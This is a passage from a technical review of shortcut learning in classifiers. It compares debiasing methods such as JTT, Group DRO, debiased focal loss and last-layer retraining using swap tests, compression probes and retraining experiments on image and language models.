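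JTT's results on UrbanCars show why these measures need to be kept apart. Alavi rebuilt the dataset and trained each method with three seeds. The accuracies below are calculated from the average gaps, and the last two columns show how many test predictions changed when Alavi swapped only the background or only the object:

| Method | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead | Changed by background swap | Changed by object swap |
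|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.2% | 88.4% | 37.1% | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| JTT | 91.0% | 75.8% | 75.7% | 14.6% | 13.7% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 88.2% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 8.6% | 5.4% |
| Edits covering both shortcuts | 96.8% | 95.2% | 97.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 71.2% and nearly closed the background gap. When the object was misleading, JTT's accuracy was about the same whether or not the background was misleading too. The background still affected individual images, since swapping it changed 14.6% of JTT's predictions. This effect was not visible in the average accuracies because the gains and losses cancelled out.

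With JTT, the object gap also widened from −10.1 to −16.4, and accuracy fell by almost 13 points where only the object was misleading. The size of the widening is uncertain because the gap's standard deviation across seeds was 4.7 points, but Li and colleagues found a change in the same direction. Swapping the object changed fewer predictions than before, so there is no sign that JTT made the network more sensitive to the object. It is more likely that the network lost the help it had been getting from the background and became less accurate in general.

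In one of the experiments on cats and dogs, the ERM network trained with one random seed barely used the stripes at first, and randomising them changed its score by 0.08 on average. After Alavi covered the other three shortcuts and retrained the network, it relied more on the stripes, and the same test changed the score by 2.97.

Counting changed predictions can miss shortcuts when several carry the same information. In the experiment with eight shortcuts, randomising any one of them changed at most 1.3% of ERM's predictions, because the other seven still supported the same answer. A search based on changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five seeds, while one based on changes in the model's score found all eight in every seed.

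There is some evidence of the same problem in language models. Alavi fine-tuned BERT to judge sentence pairs, and JTT raised accuracy from 20.0% to 33.8% on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads. But when a language model changed details of ordinary pairs that shouldn't affect the label, such as names, style or formatting, JTT's predictions changed 15.2% of the time, compared with 10.9% for ERM. JTT's accuracy on ordinary pairs also fell from 84.6% to 79.7%, so the model may have become less stable in general rather than shifting its reliance to a particular cue.

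## Measurements of what the network still encodes

The swap tests in the previous section measure only a model's output. Under a stricter standard, a shortcut is removed only when the network's internal representation no longer encodes it. A model can pass the swap tests without meeting this standard.

In most classifiers, the early layers turn an input into a list of numbers, called the representation, and a final linear layer turns those numbers into a prediction. Suppose a film review's representation has one number for its evaluative words and one for the name it mentions. A final layer with coefficients (1, 0) gives the name no weight, so deleting "Spielberg" leaves the prediction unchanged. But the representation still contains the name, and a new final layer trained on the hundred Spielberg reviews would use it again.

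### Probes and compression

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict some property of the input from a frozen representation. If a probe can predict which reviews mention Spielberg, the representation encodes that information. Accuracy is a crude measure of this, because two probes can reach 95% even though one needed a hundred training examples and the other ten thousand.

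Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that also counts the effort. It is the number of bits needed to send the property's labels to someone who already has the representations. A label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits if the probe gave it probability $p$, so it costs 0.15 bits at $p = 0.9$ and 1 bit at $p = 0.5$. The sender transmits a first block of $t_1$ labels at full price, which is $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible values. A probe trained on those labels predicts the next block, a new probe trained on everything sent so far predicts the block after that, and so on:

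$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid h_j), \qquad C = \frac{N \log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

Here $h_j$ is the representation of example $j$, $y_j$ is its label, $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, and $N$ is the total number of labels. The ratio $C$ is the compression. A value of 1 means the representation does not help, and higher values mean the property is easier to extract.

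### Probes of models trained to avoid shortcuts

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021; *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*) used compression to test methods that had improved accuracy on examples where shortcuts mislead. They fine-tuned BERT separately on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER (a set of claims to check against evidence), with five random seeds for each. On SNLI and MultiNLI, they probed for overlap (every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise) and subsequence (the hypothesis appears within the premise in the same order). On all three datasets, they also probed for any of 27 negation words in the hypothesis or claim. Each probing dataset had equal numbers of examples with and without the property.

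All the methods rely on a weak model that mostly learns shortcuts. Debiased focal loss weights each example by $(1-p_b)^\gamma$, where $p_b$ is the weak model's probability for the correct label. Product of experts adds the log-probabilities of the weak and main models during training, so the main model gains little by repeating what the weak one predicts. Confidence regularisation softens the training targets where the weak model is confident. The weak model was a classifier with hand-picked features, a BERT trained on a small subset of the data, or TinyBERT, a much smaller network.

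These are some of the results on MultiNLI. The HANS columns show accuracy on pairs where the shortcut wrongly suggests entailment:

| Model | Overlap, compression | Overlap, HANS | Subsequence, compression | Subsequence, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
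| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made both shortcuts easier to extract, and they were easier still to extract from all eight debiased models. For the overlap probe's 18,542 training examples, a compression of 3.2 corresponds to about 5,800 bits and one of 4.8 to about 3,900. When Mendelson and Belinkov raised $\gamma$ from 1 to 4 to strengthen debiased focal loss, compression rose again.

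The pattern was weaker elsewhere. For negation words, compression rose from 3.48 to between 4.41 and 5.24 on SNLI, but only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31 on FEVER. For overlap and subsequence on SNLI, confidence regularisation and one version of debiased focal loss had lower compression than ordinary fine-tuning. In six of seven comparisons, methods that raised accuracy more also tended to raise compression more, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was negation on MultiNLI, where the correlation was −0.26. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, and none is individually statistically significant.

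Mendelson and Belinkov also probed for nine general linguistic properties, such as tense. The debiased models averaged about the same compression as the ordinary one, so debiasing had not made information in general easier to extract from their representations.

Overcorrection may explain part of the result, although the paper does not discuss it. With $\gamma = 1$ and a well-calibrated weak model, the weights follow the same rule as those of Utama and colleagues and balance the hundred Spielberg reviews. With $\gamma = 2$, the value used for most of these models, the ninety positive reviews have a total weight of 0.9 and the ten negative ones 8.1, so a review that mentions Spielberg is negative with 90% probability in the weighted data. With $\gamma = 4$, this rises to 99.9%. A large $\gamma$ can therefore make a shortcut just as predictive of the opposite label, so that encoding it still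 helps the network reduce its training loss. The HANS scores above cannot rule this out, because a model that took word overlap as a sign of non-entailment would do well on those pairs.

Unlike debiased focal loss, paired CRM does not favour examples that contradict the shortcut, so probes of a network trained with CAT might give a different result.

### A remedy applied to the representation

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, repeated the probes with plain weights of $1 - p_b$, which correspond to $\gamma = 1$. These are the compression scores and accuracies on MultiNLI:

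| Method | Overlap | Subsequence | Negation | Ordinary accuracy | All HANS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.29 | 3.21 | 2.44 | 84.2% | 61.2% |
| Weights of $1 - p_b$ | 3.68 | 3.66 | 2.53 | 82.6% | 66.2% |
| Contrastive method (DCT) | 2.79 | 2.76 | 1.88 | 84.2% | 68.3% |

The weights again made the shortcuts easier to extract, but by less than the stronger weights in the earlier study. On SNLI and FEVER, the increases were about the size of the variation between runs, and the overlap probe's accuracy on SNLI fell from 93.8% to 92.8%. The evidence that debiasing makes shortcuts easier to extract is therefore clearer for strong debiasing than for weighting in general.

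Lyu and colleagues also probed ordinary BERT at different epochs and found that the probes' accuracy changed during training for all three shortcuts. They did not do this for the weighted models, so it is unclear when in training the weighting makes a difference.

Debiasing contrastive learning (DCT) adds a loss term that pulls each example's representation towards those of examples with the same label on which the weak model is confidently wrong. DCT chooses the least similar of these examples. The term also pushes the representation away from that of a differently labelled example, the one most similar according to the weak model, which DCT chooses again each epoch. For example, an entailment pair with many shared words would move towards entailment pairs with few shared words and away from non-entailment pairs with many.

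DCT had the lowest compression and the highest accuracy on HANS, so a model can resist a shortcut without encoding it more strongly. But DCT did not erase the shortcuts, because its compression of 2.79 for overlap is well above the 1.9 that Mendelson and Belinkov measured before fine-tuning.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a representation carries both the core feature and the shortcut, the last layer determines how much each one counts. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether replacing that layer is enough. They trained networks with ERM, discarded the last layer, and fitted a new one by logistic regression on held-out data with equal numbers from every group. They called this deep feature reweighting. These are the worst-group accuracies:

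| Dataset | ERM | Same network, new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% |

These results are close to those of Group DRO, but only the held-out data needed group labels.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested ERM networks on images of birds cut out and placed on a plain grey background. A network trained with the usual backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. For a network whose training images always had a matching background, the figure rose from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained only on grey images scored 95.5%, so the other two had learned to recognise birds almost as well. ERM networks often learn the core feature but give the shortcut too much influence in the last layer.

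*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) applied the same procedure to networks trained with weights. On Waterbirds, ERM scored 68.8% and Group DRO 90.6%. With new last layers, ERM scored 91.1% and Group DRO 90.0%. Across six datasets, no weighting method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had new last layers. The weights had therefore improved the last layer far more than the representation of the core feature.

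This also helps explain why weighted networks lose worst-group accuracy late in training. Izmailov and colleagues found that training a new last layer restored much of the lost accuracy, so the network still encoded the core feature, but the old last layer had come to rely more on the shortcut.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining the last layer did not improve on ERM when the groups had the same proportions in the held-out data as in training. They also examined automatic feature reweighting, and concluded that it works mainly by balancing the groups implicitly. This method fits the last layer with weights proportional to $e^{-\gamma p}$, adjusted for class size, where $p$ is the ERM model's probability for the correct label. Without the class adjustment, it balances the groups in the Spielberg reviews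 when $\gamma$ is about 2.7, so the right setting again depends on the strength of the shortcut.

A shortcut can still influence a network whose worst-group accuracy has improved. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) concluded from medical data that networks with a retrained last layer remain susceptible to shortcuts.

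### Networks that lack the core feature

Waterbirds is a favourable case because most networks have learned about birds before they are trained on it. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer for Waterbirds on a ResNet-50 whose other layers had been trained only on ImageNet. This network reached 88.2%, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning. When they started the same kind of network from random weights, fitting a new last layer did not give competitive results.

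Alavi retrained only the last layer of each network on images with edited shortcuts, without using group labels. On the bird photographs with two shortcuts, this raised a pretrained network's worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from training the whole network on the edited images. On the cats and dogs with four shortcuts, where the network had started from random values, retraining the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% from training the whole network. Alavi concludes that this network never represented the animals.

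The two tasks also differ in difficulty, network size and number of shortcuts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. A coin toss would score about 50% in every group, so a score of 19.0% means the retrained layer was still following the shortcuts in its worst group. This layer could not make good use of the core feature, but the network may have encoded some of it in a form that a linear layer cannot extract.

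A theoretical result in *Freeze then Train* (2022) fits the contrast. In a two-layer linear network, ERM is guaranteed to learn features good enough for a new last layer only if the core feature is less noisy than the shortcut. In Alavi's images of cats and dogs, the core feature is noisier than any of the shortcuts. *Complexity Matters* (2024) also shows, in a simplified setting, that a learned shortcut weakens the gradient the rest of the network would use to learn the core feature.

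How well a network encodes the core feature depends on how difficult that feature is, even when it has no noise. Kirichenko and colleagues joined an easy handwritten digit, which served as the shortcut, to a harder image that determined the label. When the two always agreed in training, the networks had 0% accuracy in the worst group. A new last layer could still classify the harder image if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the two agreed in 99% of training examples, a new last layer could classify the photographs too.

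### Encoding a shortcut in order to discount it

A successful probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. Mendelson and Belinkov write that more extractable bias is "not necessarily a bad trait". A model that judges whether two sentences contradict each other has to notice the word "not", though it shouldn't treat every "not" as a sign of contradiction.

A network may also need to encode the shortcut in order to cancel it. Suppose that a review's representation consists of two numbers, $a = e + n$ and $b = n$, where $e$ is the evidence from the evaluative words and $n$ is the influence of the name. A last layer that reads only $a$ relies partly on the name, but it can remove that influence by computing $a - b = e$. Erasing only $b$ would then make the prediction rely on the name again. Giving more weight to examples where the name misleads would reward this subtraction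 and could make $b$ more prominent. The probes cannot show whether BERT did something similar, because they do not measure how the last layer combines its inputs.

Information can also remain because nothing removes it. *Complexity Matters* proves that, in its simplified setting, learned shortcut features persist after the network learns the core feature.

### Whether a retained shortcut returns

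Retained information matters more if someone will train the model further. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies, then retrained only its last layer on the original, biased data. For each occupation, they compared how often the model correctly classified women and men, and correlated this gap with the share of women in the occupation. A correlation of zero would mean no link to the stereotype:

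| Fine-tuning data | Gender compression | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Rarer gender drawn more often | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Examples discarded until balanced | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Discarding examples more than halved the correlation, but most of it returned with the new last layer. Balanced sampling, which gives rare examples more weight by drawing them more often, doubled gender compression relative to ordinary fine-tuning. RoBERTa's compression was 10.12 before any fine-tuning, so balanced sampling did not add gender information overall. Ordinary fine-tuning discarded much of the gender information already in the model, and balanced sampling preserved more of it.

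Training on counterfactual edits had a more lasting effect. In a second task, which required working out whom a pronoun refers to, the model scored 6.63 points higher on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on those that did not. Adding copies with the genders swapped cut this gap to 2.30 points and lowered gender compression from 1.98 to 1.50. When the last layer was retrained, the gap was 3.67 points for this model and 6.07 for the original. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) likewise reports that counterfactual augmentation roughly halved gender compression in the final layer of the larger BERT model, from 23.08 to 11.98, but no method removed gender entirely.

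Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, ran a similar test on weighted image networks. They trained ResNet-18 to recognise blond hair in CelebA, froze everything except the last layer, and fitted a new one on the ordinary training data. In another experiment, they continued to train the whole network with ERM for 30 epochs. The gender column shows how accurately a probe identified the person's gender, and the others show worst-group accuracy:

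| Training method | Original network | New last layer, biased data | After 30 more epochs of ERM | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% | 40.0% | 40.9% | 93.2% |
| JTT | 81.1% | 36.5% | 42.8% | 93.4% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 42.6% | 92.5% |
| Group DRO with alignment penalty | 88.0% | 64.1% | 44.4% | 72.2% |

JTT and Group DRO roughly doubled worst-group accuracy, but the gain disappeared when a new last layer was trained on their representations with biased data. Deng and colleagues' alignment penalty brings the average representations of men and women with the same hair colour closer together. It made gender harder to extract and kept more of the worst-group accuracy when the last layer was replaced in the same way.

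The results of continued training are harder to interpret. The network with the penalty also dropped to 44.4%, although it had started with less accessible gender information. Ordinary training on biased data can evidently teach the shortcut again, so the drop does not prove that the network had retained it. The frozen networks are better evidence because their representations could not change. But their worst-group accuracy may have fallen partly because blond people are rare in the training data, which makes any unweighted last layer less likely to predict "blond".

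The penalty also removed information that other tasks might need. The accuracy of a probe for lipstick fell from 88.4% to 67.8% with Group DRO, probably because wearing lipstick correlates strongly with gender in these photographs.

### Interventions inside the network

An experimenter can test more directly whether the network uses a feature by altering the representation and observing the predictions. Deng and colleagues removed the direction that separates the average representation of men from that of women. With JTT, the resulting change in accuracy differed by 55.5 points between the groups they compared. More women than men in the data are blond, so the direction also partly encodes hair colour. Although the large difference suggests heavy reliance on gender, they therefore do not treat it as proof that the network uses gender.

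*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) instead edits the parameters of fine-tuned language models. It takes the change that fine-tuning made to each parameter matrix, splits it into components, and deletes the smallest ones. On four datasets with natural shortcuts, this reduced reliance on the shortcut while preserving task accuracy, without group labels or retraining. The result suggests that the core feature and the shortcut can occupy partly separate components of the same update. It does not show where a model trained on weighted examples stores a shortcut, because these models had undergone ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers planted in film reviews a marker that perfectly matched the label, the separation disappeared, and only undoing the fine-tuning removed the shortcut.
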